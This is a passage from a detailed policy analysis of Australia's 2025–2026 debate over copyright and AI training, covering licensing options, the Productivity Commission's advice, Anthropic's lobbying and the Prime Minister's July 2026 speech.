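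Lawyers disagree about how widely the decision applies. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens companies like Anthropic. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, criticises the decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It thinks the headnotes should not have been protected, because there are only so many ways to state a point of law. Ross also used the headnotes to compete directly with their publisher, whereas Anthropic does not use Claude to sell copies of anyone's novel. That makes the ruling weaker evidence against Anthropic than Madigan suggests, although Chhabria's argument about a flooded market could partly make up for that weakness.

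The Treasury was therefore right that American law was unsettled, and the rulings since March have strengthened its case. Anthropic still had some basis for confidence. In February the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) that judges were moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though it expected no final answers that year. But Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review his reasoning on training in that case. In November a closely watched suit against OpenAI drew more than 50 briefs from outside groups, the journalist Andrew Albanese reported in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* (2026).

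### How the long tail argument works

The long tail argument rests on the cost of making a deal. A small copyright owner may be happy to license a book for a modest fee that a developer would happily pay, but finding the owner and agreeing a contract can cost more than the licence is worth.

Suppose a developer in Queensland wants to train on 10,000 Australian books that are self-published or out of print. Each book is worth A$300 to the developer, and each owner would accept A$50. For each book, the developer has to work out who owns the rights, which may have passed to the author's children or reverted from a publisher that has since closed, then find the owner's address, explain the offer, agree terms and arrange payment. If this takes five hours at A$80 an hour, the developer would spend A$400 on staff time to buy a A$50 licence. The A$450 total is more than the book is worth to the developer,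 who therefore leaves it out, and the owner gets nothing. Licensing all 10,000 books this way would cost A$4 million in staff time to pay their owners A$500,000.

The argument depends heavily on the fee. If each book were worth A$5,000 to the developer and owners charged A$4,300, about what Anthropic is paying per book in the American settlement, the A$400 would not stop the deal. But Anthropic agreed to pay that settlement amount as compensation for piracy, under the threat of much higher damages, so it is a poor guide to the price of an ordinary licence. Nobody in the Australian debate has shown what a single obscure book is worth to a company training on millions.

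The settlement offers better evidence about the other part of the calculation, the cost of finding owners. The administrator gathered addresses from author groups, more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office, Amazon and other sources. It sent notices to 594,945 possible owners, and the notices not returned as undeliverable covered 99.5 per cent of the listed works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works. The court expected administration to cost about US$15 million, or roughly US$31 a work. That is far below the A$400 in the invented example and suggests that a well-organised search can find most owners of commercially published books cheaply.

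There are reasons not to rely too much on that figure. Every book on the list had an official number and a registration, so the administrator started with good records, whereas a blog post or a photograph on a small website usually has no registration. The list also covered less than a tenth of the estimated five million unique works in the pirate libraries. Owners had a reason to reply because they stood to receive about US$3,000 a book, and they would probably ignore many letters offering A$50.

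Because the case was a class action, the settlement bound even owners who did nothing, whereas a developer that needs permission can't treat silence as consent. Even a careful search can miss people. The final approval order describes an author in Mexico, Esquivel, who heard about the case from a friend one day after the deadline to opt out. She spoke Spanish and could not understand the notice. The judge let her and her co-author opt out late. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, had arrived on time.

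### The reply from collecting societies

Rights holders answer that collecting societies exist to solve this problem. In the invented example, suppose one society represents all 10,000 owners and negotiating a single agreement costs the developer A$200,000. That adds A$20 to the A$50 fee for each book. The total of A$70 is well below the A$300 the book is worth, so the developer gets its data and every owner gets paid.

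In September 2026, Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music collecting society APRA AMCOS, said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI, which had named copyright as a barrier to training in Australia, but the offer applied to AI companies generally. For music, it is a strong answer to the problem of many small rights holders, because songwriters already license their songs through the society and could never deal with every radio station or café individually.

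Collective licensing is a weaker answer for text, where Copyright Agency's AI licences were still at the consultation stage in March 2026. Many self-published novelists and most people who write online belong to no collecting society, so an ordinary collective licence would not cover them. The long tail argument is strongest for these owners. It supports some collective arrangement that extends beyond a society's members, but it is not a reason to leave the owners unpaid. It also does not settle whether they should have the right to refuse, since a scheme can let owners withdraw and still spare developers from having to find each one.

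### The deals already signed

The creative industries also argue that licensing already works without a new law. In March 2026, days before Amodei's visit, several of their organisations held an event at Parliament House. ARIA's *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026), an account by the record industry's trade body, lists recent agreements:

- **News:** Google with the news agency AAP, and OpenAI with The Guardian and News Corp.
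- **Music:** the music generator Udio with Merlin, which licenses recordings for independent labels, as well as agreements between AI platforms and Universal, Warner and Sony.
- **Images:** Canva with Getty Images.

ARIA also listed publishing among the industries with licences for AI training, but it named no book deal. In May, the Australian Writers' Guild, Nine Entertainment, News Corp and fifteen other organisations made the same case in a joint statement against reopening the law, Australasian Lawyer reported.

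These agreements show that large owners and AI companies can reach terms, but ARIA gave no prices and did not say which of the named deals cover training. Most of the sellers control large catalogues, so a developer can license a lot of material in one negotiation. Merlin is the most useful example for small rights holders because it combines many smaller labels into one seller. But those labels had already organised themselves, unlike the owners of scattered web pages.

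The law also affects whether a market like this can exist. Rebecca Costello, who runs The Guardian in Australia, told the Parliament House event that no market works when a company can take something for free and then charge for it. In the United States, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to one. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objected that such a market already existed and that he had not explained why he ignored it. If developers can rely on fair use, they have less reason to pay, so a thin licensing market in the United States would not prove that licensing is impractical.

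### The dispute with the ABC

Anthropic's dealings with large rights holders became a public issue on 21 July 2026, the day after the American settlement won approval. Hugh Marks, head of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, told a media industry audience that Anthropic was in commercial negotiations to pay for ABC content to train its models. He said the company wanted news and video but was particularly interested in radio and other audio, and he thought the attraction was "the way that information is presented".

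Anthropic denied Marks's claim that it was in talks to license ABC content. A spokesperson said the company was surprised by the remarks, "as we are not in commercial negotiations with ABC for licensing their content". How (2026), in *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content*, reported both statements but no document that would show who was right. The denial covers only commercial negotiations, so there may have been an early conversation that Marks took more seriously than Anthropic did. Marks may also have overstated the position.

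The ABC would be much easier to negotiate with than 10,000 separate authors because it is one organisation with a legal department and a large archive, although some programmes may contain music or freelance work that belongs to others. If Anthropic wanted that archive and had not begun to negotiate for it, the large number of small rights holders would not explain why. It would also not explain why Turvey stopped emailing big American publishers in 2024. Treasury officials had advised Chalmers in their brief to encourage talks with large rights holders, and the difficulty of dealing with small ones is no reason to reject that advice.

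Anthropic reasonably answers that licences from large owners would not be enough. Alsup accepted that a developer needs hundreds of thousands of books to train a model even when books are a small part of the data, and millions if it uses nothing else. A company that licensed the ABC, News Corp and every major publisher could still infringe copyright in Australia if its dataset included one small owner's work without permission. That is a good reason for a scheme to cover owners who would be too expensive to find. It does not justify letting a developer use the ABC's archive without the ABC's agreement, or making a large owner accept a price it did not negotiate.

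## The copyright exception Australia rejected in 2025 and the licensing options that remained

In August 2025, the month Anthropic agreed settlement terms with the American authors, the Productivity Commission raised the possibility of letting AI developers copy works in Australia without permission. The Commission is an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, and Chalmers had asked it to look for reforms that would raise productivity. The government rejected the idea less than three months later and began consulting on licensing instead.

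### The exception under discussion

Milicevic and Giles list three options from the Commission's interim report: no change to the law, measures to make licensing easier, and a new fair dealing exception for text and data mining. The Commission asked for views on the exception but did not recommend it. On 30 September Stephen King, one of the two commissioners running the inquiry, told a Senate committee that a key aim of the report, which used copyright as a case study, was to get the government to check existing laws for gaps that AI had created.

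The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended an American-style fair use defence in 2013, partly to allow text and data mining, and the Productivity Commission took a similar view in 2016. The 2025 proposal was a narrower fair dealing exception. It would have covered only copying that was fair, so publishers with licences to sell might have kept some bargaining power. But developers would not have known which uses were fair until courts ruled on them, unless Parliament or a regulator set criteria.

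The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade. That figure covers all uses of AI, including by businesses that will never train a model, and does not measure the effect of a text and data mining exception. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) reported that the Commission also forecast a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity, or output per hour worked.

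According to the Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), nobody had modelled how a change in copyright law would affect investment in AI training in Australia. The nearest evidence was a consultants' estimate that a commercial exception in Britain would raise investment in activities related to text and data mining by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission considered very modest for an economy of that size. It also warned that removing the copyright barrier might not be enough to attract training, since developers care about electricity prices and skilled staff too.

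### What technology companies and creators argued

Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia and former chief executive of the software company Atlassian, said Australia could host data centres for all of South-East Asia. He complained that Australia's copyright laws were "out of sync with the rest of the world" and discouraged AI companies from training or hosting their models there. His complaint was reasonable about training, but copyright is much less of an obstacle to hosting a finished model.

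His comparison with other countries was also too simple. As far as the Productivity Commission knew, only Singapore had introduced an exception with AI training in mind, and no country had added one since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In the European Union, copyright owners were opting out in so many different ways that developers struggled to tell which works they could use.

Researchers and schools asked for a narrower exception, limited to non-commercial work. CSIRO, the national science agency, told the Commission that its scientists could not confidently rely on the defence for research or study when they built AI models. The group that negotiates copyright fees for schools objected to paying for web pages whose owners had never expected payment. The publisher Wiley and others replied that scientific results may later have commercial uses, which would make the boundary hard to police.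 Either way, such an exception would have done little for Anthropic.

Organisations representing writers, publishers and musicians told the inquiry they opposed an exception. The Australian Publishers Association argued that free copying would destroy the business case for investing in new work, leading to fewer titles and lost jobs. ARIA and its sister body for recording licences warned of damage to a music industry worth A$8.78 billion. The Australian Society of Authors also wanted a rule requiring developers to disclose what they had trained on, since writers can't sue over copying they don't know about.

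Some music bodies, including APRA AMCOS, had commissioned forecasts of how much income creators would lose to AI. The Commission treated these as highly uncertain, because AI might also speed up creators' work and raise audiences' incomes. The forecasts are also hard to use against an exception, because a model trained in Oregon can compete with a Sydney songwriter whatever Australian law says about training. Much of the predicted loss could therefore occur without any change to the Act. The exception would have put a smaller sum at risk, the fees that developers might pay to train in Australia.

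### The government's decision and the Commission's advice

In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges emerging from AI*, Rowland announced on 26 October 2025 that the government would not consider a text and data mining exception. She said it would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". That fairly describes the broad exception some companies wanted. It fits the Commission's version less well, under which courts could have refused to excuse copying that harmed the market for a work.

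Rowland asked the reference group to consider whether to create a paid collective licence for AI or keep voluntary licensing, how copyright applies to material that people make with AI, and how to make enforcement cheaper. The group met two days later.

The Commission finished its final report on 10 December and, according to Ashurst's *AI and Copyright*, released it on 19 December. It now advised the government to leave copyright law unchanged and monitor three things for three years: the market for licensing ordinary web pages, the effect of AI on creators' royalties, and how foreign courts interpret their own exceptions. If problems remained after that, the government could set up an independent review.

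The advice rested on how easily developers could license different kinds of material. The Commission thought they could license books, films, music and journalism fairly easily, because the owners are known and already sell licences. It thought most of the open web, with more than 200 million active sites by one estimate, was close to impossible to license. Yet Common Crawl, which runs a free archive of web pages, estimates that the archive supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the training data for many large language models. The Commission knew of only two large platforms that had sold access to their users' posts, Reddit and Stack Exchange.

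This is the best official support for Anthropic's long tail argument, but the Commission still did not think it justified changing the law yet. An exception might prevent a licensing market that was about to develop. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, was building tools that let a website charge AI companies each time their software visits. An exception would also be hard to reverse, because repealing it would not undo the training already done. And if American courts narrowed fair use, developers would need licences in the United States as well, and Australia would become relatively more attractive without changing its law. The September 2026 ruling against Ross Intelligence was a small step in that direction.

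The Commission said waiting would maximise productivity. It had not modelled the alternatives, so this was a judgement, although a defensible one when the benefits were unknown and the harm might be permanent. Its position also differed from the government's. Rowland had rejected an exception outright, while the Commission thought the case for one could become stronger if web licensing failed to develop and creators' incomes held up.

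### The three licensing options

After the October meeting, the Attorney-General's Department sent the reference group a consultation paper, with replies due by 11 December. The paper offered three options, which differed in who controls the use of a work.

| | Voluntary licensing (the existing rule) | Statutory licence | Extended collective licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who grants permission** | The owner, or a collecting society the owner has authorised | Parliament, through the Copyright Act | An authorised collecting society, for members and non-members |
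| **Who sets the price** | The owner or society and the developer, by negotiation | The society and the developer, or the Copyright Tribunal if they cannot agree | The society and the developer, by negotiation |
| **What an unwilling owner can do** | Refuse, or simply not reply | Nothing, except collect the payment | Opt out |

The Tribunal, a specialist body that rules on licence fees, already has a role under voluntary licensing. Milicevic and Giles note that a developer can apply to it if a collecting society refuses a licence or asks an unreasonable price. The developer has no such recourse against a novelist who licenses her own books.

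Under Australia's existing statutory licences, a user can start copying before the fee is settled, as long as it promises in writing to pay a fair amount. An extended collective licence would not take effect until the collecting society and the developer had agreed on all the terms, so the society could hold out for a better price or for limits on what the developer did with the works.

Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) sets out how an extended scheme could work, based largely on British and Scandinavian rules:

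1. A developer or a collecting society identifies a type of use that involves many works, such as training a model on documentaries.
2. A society that represents many of the owners asks its members for consent. Under the British test, a substantial proportion must agree.
3. The society applies to a regulator, probably the competition authority, for permission to license non-members' works as well.
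4. The society advertises the scheme, and any owner can withdraw some or all of their works.
5. The society negotiates a licence with the developer, then shares the fees among members and non-members on equal terms.

A developer that complied with the licence would be safe from infringement claims by owners who had not opted out. That is close to the certainty about liability that the Treasury later expected Anthropic to request, but it would be incomplete because the developer would have to remove the works of everyone who opted out.

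The department asked what would happen if an owner withdrew halfway through training, or after the model was on sale. Screenrights replied that the licence could cover this. The parties could agree, for instance, that a withdrawal affects only later models, but an owner who discovered the scheme late would then be unable to refuse the use of their work in earlier ones.

The Commission's more basic doubt was whether such a scheme could work for the open web, where the society would have to keep records on up to hundreds of millions of sites and divide the money among their owners. Developers might also stay away if they could still train for free overseas.

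### How rights holders and businesses responded

The two collecting societies disagreed about extended licensing. Screenrights supported it after surveying its members, who include producers, writers and directors. Of those who replied, 64.2 per cent were willing to license their work to AI developers or did not object. Among that group, 82.3 per cent thought they could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could.

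The other 35.8 per cent would not license to AI developers, which was one reason Screenrights opposed a statutory licence. Screenrights runs several such licences for education and broadcasting and considers them efficient, but it argued that commercial AI lacked the public purpose needed to override an owner's refusal. It was also concerned about Indigenous cultural material, which communities may have reasons to withhold regardless of the fee.

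Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) reached a different conclusion for text and images. Because the society already had voluntary arrangements, it expected an extended scheme to add little material at a disproportionate administrative cost. It also saw no current need for a statutory licence, but asked to help shape any scheme if the government later decided that the market had failed.

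Much of this disagreement probably comes from the kinds of work involved. Several people may own rights in one film, and Screenrights said that a voluntary collective licence can fail because some rights holders never answer its letters. Copyright Agency had less trouble assembling rights and was already selling businesses a licence that let staff include news articles in prompts for AI tools. But that licence does not permit training, so it is weak evidence that a developer could license enough text to build a model.

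Copyright Agency thought developers lacked a reason to buy licences. A company that discloses nothing about its data may see little risk in copying without one. Copyright Agency suggested that the government require lawfully sourced content in the AI products it buys and the projects it funds, and offer tax incentives for using licensed Australian works. It also mentioned a French proposal to presume that an AI company has used a work unless the company proves otherwise.

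Anthropic did not take part, but two large business groups did. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, backed voluntary licensing and opposed both alternatives in its *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025). It cited deals between AI developers and news publishers as proof that the market was working, and feared that a statutory scheme would replace negotiation with lobbying over rates. It wrongly said that both alternatives would force owners to license regardless of their wishes, since owners could leave an extended scheme.

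The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI* also called voluntary licensing the "backbone" of the system. But the council, which represents the country's largest employers, wanted developers to have legal certainty when training on lawfully accessed material, and owners to signal any objection through website settings or a registry. If developers could copy whenever an owner had not objected, the proposal would be very close to the European exception with an opt-out, which the government had just ruled out.

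Both sides therefore supported voluntary licensing, though for different reasons. Copyright Agency wanted owners to keep the right to refuse, while the business groups wanted to avoid a compulsory scheme, and the Business Council also hoped for more freedom to train AI. Extended licensing had less support and is still disputed. When the idea came up again in September 2026, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups wrote to Albanese that it would let developers take work without asking first.

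### A cheaper way to sue

Rowland's third priority was a possible small claims forum for copyright disputes. The Attorney-General's Department had raised the idea before the dispute over AI, in a 2022 review of copyright enforcement. It later linked the idea to infringement by AI outputs, meaning the text, pictures or music that a model produces for users.

If a chatbot gave users in Sydney several pages of a novel and the author lost A$3,000 in sales as a result, the author probably wouldn't sue, because a full court case would cost far more. A simple hearing with low fees could make the claim worth bringing. Such a hearing might help even if the company had trained the model in Oregon, because the company would be communicating the pages to people in Australia.

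The forum would do much less about training itself. It could not extend Australian law to copies made overseas, and an author who suspected copying in a Queensland data centre would still need evidence of what was in the dataset. Copyright Agency had no information on how to resolve disputes over outputs, so the consultation had not established how many authors would use a forum.

### Works whose owners cannot be found

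The government did change copyright law for orphan works, whose owners are hard to find. It introduced a bill on 5 November 2025, ten days after Rowland's announcement, according to the Parliament of Australia's bill record, *Copyright Amendment Bill 2026*. Parliament passed the bill on 31 March 2026, the day before Amodei met ministers in Canberra. The law took effect on 2 April and covers uses that began on or after that date, according to Simpsons' *Orphan works scheme introduced to the Copyright Act*.

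The law limits what the owner of an orphan work can claim if they turn up later, but it does not make copying the work legal. Copyright Agency's *Orphan works scheme* lists the conditions: the user must make a reasonably diligent but unsuccessful search for the owner shortly before using the work, keep a record of the search, and display a clear notice that the work is an orphan. If the user meets these conditions, a court can order a reasonable payment but not damages or a share of the user's profits.

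The orphan works scheme would be of little use to AI developers. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) reports that the government cautioned in its explanatory memorandum that the scheme was unlikely to permit bulk copying for AI training, because each use would require its own search and notice. Bird & Bird's *Australia Moves to Introduce Orphan Works Copyright Scheme* calls compliance for millions of works administratively impractical.

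In the earlier example of 10,000 obscure books, the developer would still have to spend much of the A$400 in staff time that made each licence too expensive. A library that wanted to train a small model on a few hundred old letters might be able to use the scheme, if it could work out how to display the notices. The scheme does not cover books whose owners the developer can find but cannot afford to negotiate with one by one, because those books are not orphans.

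## The alleged cabinet bargain and the Prime Minister's reply, June and July 2026

In the last week of March 2026, while Rowland was still consulting on licensing, Charlton said Australia's copyright settings were "not working" in the age of AI. He said the government might overhaul them to attract investment and make it easier to pursue technology companies for infringement. Creators worried that ministers were preparing to abandon the promise of October 2025. Their worry grew in June, when Senator David Pocock alleged that the government was considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for data centres and an arts fund. Albanese set out his position in a speech on 15 July.

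### The division within Labor

The Age's *Labor Split Over Renewed Push for AI* (2026) reported that ministers had split into two groups. Its unnamed senior government source placed Charlton, Ayres and the Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, on the side of the AI companies. Rowland, the arts minister Tony Burke and the communications minister Anika Wells were reassuring creators and media companies. The source was not neutral, and accused the first three of being happy "to do the bidding for big tech". But in July Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws* described much the same split, also citing unnamed Labor sources, and reported that the split had delayed a decision.

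In public the ministers sounded much closer together. Charlton told Sky News on 25 March that copyright holders should be compensated. The next day Rowland told industry groups that the government had no plans to weaken copyright protections, including through a text and data mining exception. Neither statement ruled out a statutory licence, which pays owners but doesn't let them refuse. Charlton could have supported one without contradicting his statement, while many creators would have called it a weakening of their rights. The ministers probably disagreed most about such a licence, since none of them argued publicly for letting companies train for free.

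The case for attracting AI companies went beyond construction jobs. Ayres told the Senate in June that Australia should not be "a cork bobbing on the ocean of other people's technology", and he treated local control of some of that technology as a matter of national security. According to Inside Story, Charlton had long wanted Australians to build AI as well as use it. But the government had made an explicit promise to creators, and The Age's source doubted that Albanese wanted a public fight with the music industry.

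Rights holders told The Age that no major technology company had approached them for a licence since the government ruled out an exception. Ormston said the companies were "pressuring the government" instead of negotiating. A few days later, Treasury officials suggested that Chalmers encourage Anthropic to "continue" its talks with large rights holders, which implied that talks had already begun.

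In May, eighteen media and creative organisations issued a joint statement against any relaxation of the government's position. The signatories included the ABC, ARIA, News Corp, Nine and the Australian Writers' Guild, according to So. They argued that licensing deals with AI developers were already proving workable in news, music and publishing, Australasian Lawyer reported. That is compatible with the complaint in March if developers were signing deals overseas while waiting to see whether Australian law would change. In that case, the possibility of reform would have been holding back the Australian market, because a developer has little reason to buy a licence it may soon not need.

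Technology companies thought licensing could never be enough. ABC News (2026) reported in June that Farquhar said that to train AI in Australia he would have to "cut a deal with every single recording artist in the entire world". He was exaggerating, because record labels and collecting societies can license the work of thousands of artists at once, though they don't represent every copyright owner.

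### What Pocock told the Senate

Pocock raised the matter in question time on 23 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he first reminded Ayres of the October promise and asked whether it still held. Ayres replied that the government would not undermine copyright protections. Pocock then said "it has been put to me" that the government was considering competing proposals, for either some form of carve-out or an extension of the licensing system. In exchange, he said, Australia would get a creative arts fund and a further multibillion-dollar investment in data centres, with faster approvals. He had heard that Albanese would announce the plan "on or around 15 July", and asked whether any of this was correct.

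Ayres objected to the anonymous sourcing but didn't answer the question. Sarah Henderson, a Liberal senator, interjected that Charlton was "going around doing dirty deals", and Ayres spent much of his remaining time defending Charlton. Pocock finally asked Ayres to rule out any carve-out or licensing extension. Ayres repeated that there would be "no undermining of copyright protections" and dismissed Pocock's comments on the radio station Triple J as "reckless speculation".

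Pocock's questions contained no dollar figures, but Guardian Australia reported that a whistleblower had told his office about an industry push for a carve-out in return for at least A$50 billion of data centre investment and a creators' fund supposedly worth A$350 million a year. On 1 July Pocock told the Senate that "what cabinet is considering is the ultimate dirty deal" (Lovelace, 2026, *Creators call on Australian govt to hold firm on AI copyright*). He also spoke of selling out creators for "a couple of hundred billion dollars" in data centres. That is about four times the whistleblower's minimum, so he either had another estimate or was speaking loosely.

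Pocock called this alleged proposal "the ultimate dirty deal". He was not referring to the Treasury's brief, which the department released twelve days after his speech. Australasian Lawyer treated the two separately in its article but conflated them in its headline and subheading. The deal Pocock described included a carve-out and a fund, neither of which the Treasury had proposed.

### The denials and the evidence

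The government rejected Pocock's claims as inaccurate, Guardian Australia reported. A spokesperson for Rowland repeated that the government had "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI". Neither response makes clear whether ministers had received such a proposal. Ministers rarely discuss what is before cabinet, so Ayres's failure to answer in the Senate is weak evidence either way. Part of the allegation was already public. Eight months earlier, Rowland had asked the reference group to consider a paid collective licence, which could fit Pocock's description of an extension to the licensing system.

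The October promise did not quite cover the alleged bargain. The exception Rowland had ruled out would have made copying free, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* (2025). Under the alleged deal, the companies would have paid something, but without asking permission. A minister who supported the deal could have argued that it differed from the rejected exception, though creators would have replied that permission was the main point.

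The *Australian Financial Review* provided the most support for Pocock's account. According to Guardian Australia, the newspaper reported on 7 July that Anthropic was pushing for a deal like the one he described. In So's summary, AI companies would make yearly payments to a fund, rather like a subscription, and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a text and data mining exception. Anthropic declined to comment on the copyright negotiations. If the reports were right, Anthropic was now asking for considerably more than Treasury officials had expected in March. Its position may have hardened, or the newspaper may have attributed to Anthropic a plan that several companies were discussing.

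Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock market listing. Having a second country in which to build models would presumably have appealed to investors. By July the company had filed its proposal for the listing with US regulators.

Guardian Australia's unnamed industry and government sources played down the prospect of a deal with Anthropic or anyone else. The same article reported that the government had heard that leading AI companies saw copyright as a "main barrier" to investing in training. Press reports therefore gave some independent evidence that companies were lobbying for a trade of this kind and that ministers disagreed about copyright. They did not establish that cabinet had considered the trade, and the whistleblower remained the only source for the A$350 million. The whistleblower was right that Albanese would make an announcement about AI on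 15 July, which suggests some knowledge of the government's plans, but Albanese announced no such bargain.

The alleged A$50 billion investment was plausible in size. It was more than twice the financing Anthropic had estimated for its 1.4-gigawatt tender, which might need up to A$21.6 billion. But ABC News reported that, according to industry sources, the company wanted 5 gigawatts by 2030 to help train its models. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would require about A$62 billion to A$77 billion. Anthropic would not comment on the 5-gigawatt figure.

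### A similar scheme from a charity

A written scheme resembling the alleged deal had reached two ministers' offices in May. It came from Good Ancestors, a non-profit concerned with fairness between generations that usually campaigns for tighter regulation of AI. The group sent Charlton's office a draft on 15 May, and on 20 May that office introduced it to an adviser in Rowland's office. In August, the industry department, DISR (2026), released emails recording these contacts. There is nothing in the emails connecting the scheme with cabinet, and neither A$50 billion nor A$350 million appears in them.

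The group's chief executive set out the scheme publicly in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), which appeared the day before Pocock questioned Ayres. It had two parts:

- **A training permit.** A developer would pay the government a fee, follow its expectations of data centres and let Australian rights holders opt out. In return, copyright would no longer restrict its training in Australia.
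- **A public fund.** The government would pay creators from its general budget. The model was the Public Lending Right, under which it already compensates authors and publishers for sales they lose when libraries lend their books.

Keeping the payments separate was meant to avoid having to work out whose works are in a dataset before anyone can be paid, a problem that has troubled other countries. The government could instead pay creators according to some other measure, such as how much they had published. This arrangement also differs from the plan in the *Australian Financial Review*, under which the companies would pay into the fund themselves.

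Good Ancestors repeated the long tail argument and added that Australian licences do not cover all the foreign works that developers use in training. It thought Australia would lose bargaining power if developers chose Canada or Japan, and that creators would get little or nothing for training done there. The permit would not let developers bypass paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to protected archives. These are reasonable arguments for some kind of scheme. The group's claim that its scheme would pay creators more than direct licensing is weaker, because it estimated neither amount. The threat that companies would leave is also hard to assess, because the Productivity Commission had found no modelling of it.

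The group called its permit "the opposite" of a text and data mining exception because developers would have to pay and accept conditions. But in a 25 March email it had acknowledged that a deal would need "movement on a copyright training exemption". For a novelist, the permit would work much like an exception with an opt-out, except that the novelist might later receive some money from a public fund.

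### What the fund would have been worth

A fund of A$350 million a year would equal 0.7 per cent of the A$50 billion the companies would spend on data centres. That spending would happen once, probably over several years, while the payments to the fund would continue. After ten years they would total A$3.5 billion, or 7 per cent of the investment. If the investment were closer to the A$200 billion that Pocock seemed to suggest, the yearly share would be below 0.2 per cent.

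Those percentages measure the size of the offer but are a poor test of whether it was fair. Investors would own the data centres and expect to profit from them, so the A$50 billion would not be a payment to Australia. It would be fairer to compare the offer with what developers would pay to license the same works, but no one had produced a reliable figure for that.

The amount each creator would have received is also unclear. The independent MP Sophie Scamps told Parliament on 25 June, in *Adjournment Debate on AI and the Future of the Arts*, that the creative industries employ "hundreds of thousands" of people. If A$350 million a year were divided equally, 200,000 people would get A$1,750 each, and 500,000 would get A$700 each. Both numbers of recipients are illustrative. Employment is an imperfect guide to how many creators would have been paid, since it includes office staff and may miss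 a novelist who earns a living as a teacher.

Scamps also put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at more than A$60 billion, about 170 times the size of the fund. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors told Lovelace that such funds were worth less than a tenth of a per cent of the companies' valuations and were "frankly insulting". Her arithmetic holds even for Anthropic alone, which expected to be valued at more than a trillion dollars when it listed. But she was comparing one year's payment with the value of a whole company, which makes any annual fee look small.

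Many creators considered the amount a secondary concern. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of Copyright Agency, said a fund would leave their rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities" and the generosity of technology companies. Unlike a statutory licence, which most of these creators also disliked, a fund need not give owners a legal right to payment or let them dispute the price in the Copyright Tribunal. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp in Australia, wanted AI companies to negotiate directly with the owners of the content they needed.

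The novelist Anna Funder joined musicians and other writers at Parliament House at the start of July and told reporters, "We don't want patrons". She wanted her rights instead of a fund. By then, more than 12,000 people and organisations had signed an open letter to the government, according to Lovelace. The signatories were particularly concerned that AI companies would irreversibly absorb First Nations songs, stories and languages. A yearly payment would not resolve this concern because some communities would want to refuse at any price.

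A fund could pay people who write blog posts and obscure books, an advantage its critics tended to overlook. No developer would ever contact these writers, and they would earn nothing from deals between AI companies and News Corp. But a fund can supplement a licensing scheme as easily as replace it.

### Albanese's speech of 15 July

Albanese sided with creators in *AI in Australia's interests*, his speech at the University of Sydney. He said writers, musicians, artists and journalists "must retain ownership and control of their work", and "our laws will spell that out, plain as day". He also said no company should train on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control over "the price and value of their work", and called anything less "theft".

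In the same speech, he said his government was serious about attracting leading AI companies and wanted more of them to develop AI in Australia. He thought no country had yet given artists enough control over AI training, and that Australia could best protect them by being "active and involved". This was a reply to both groups of ministers, since creators would get control and the government would keep looking for a way to have AI built locally.

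Albanese also announced national standards for AI, beginning with mandatory rules on where large data centres could go and how they used power and water. The government aimed to introduce legislation early in 2027. He didn't say whether that bill would include the promised copyright provisions, whether Parliament would amend the Copyright Act separately, or whether the existing Act already covered most of what he wanted.

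An Office of AI began work that day in Albanese's department. He asked it to coordinate the design of the standards and ministers' work on AI, in close cooperation with Ayres and Charlton. Michael West Media's *‘Getting this right’* (2026) listed intellectual property among the subjects the office would address. Albanese did not say that the office would take over copyright, and he described Rowland as the minister running the consultation. Creators could worry that the office would work most closely with the two ministers keenest on AI investment. The office also brought the dispute closer to Albanese, who could settle it.

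Most creative organisations were pleased. Copyright Agency (2026) welcomed what it saw as a commitment to resist pressure from AI developers. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quoted ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, as saying that artists would decide what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company". Miller urged the government to act on the plan quickly. Two days after the speech, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, still described copyright reform as unresolved.

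### The licensing models that remained possible

Albanese did not mention text and data mining or name a licensing model. Ayres was more specific in an interview the following week, saying the government was "not moving towards a text and data mining exemption". Whether the other options are consistent with the speech depends on what "control" means.

| | Can the artist control the use? | Can the artist control the price? | Fit with the speech |
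|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary licensing** | Yes, by refusing | Yes, by negotiating | Clear |
| **Extended collective licence** | Yes, but only by opting out | Partly, since a society negotiates and an unhappy owner can leave | Arguable |
| **Training permit and fund** | Yes, but only by opting out | No | Poor |
| **Statutory licence** | No | Partly, through a society or the Copyright Tribunal | Poor |
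| **Exception without an opt-out** | No | No | None |

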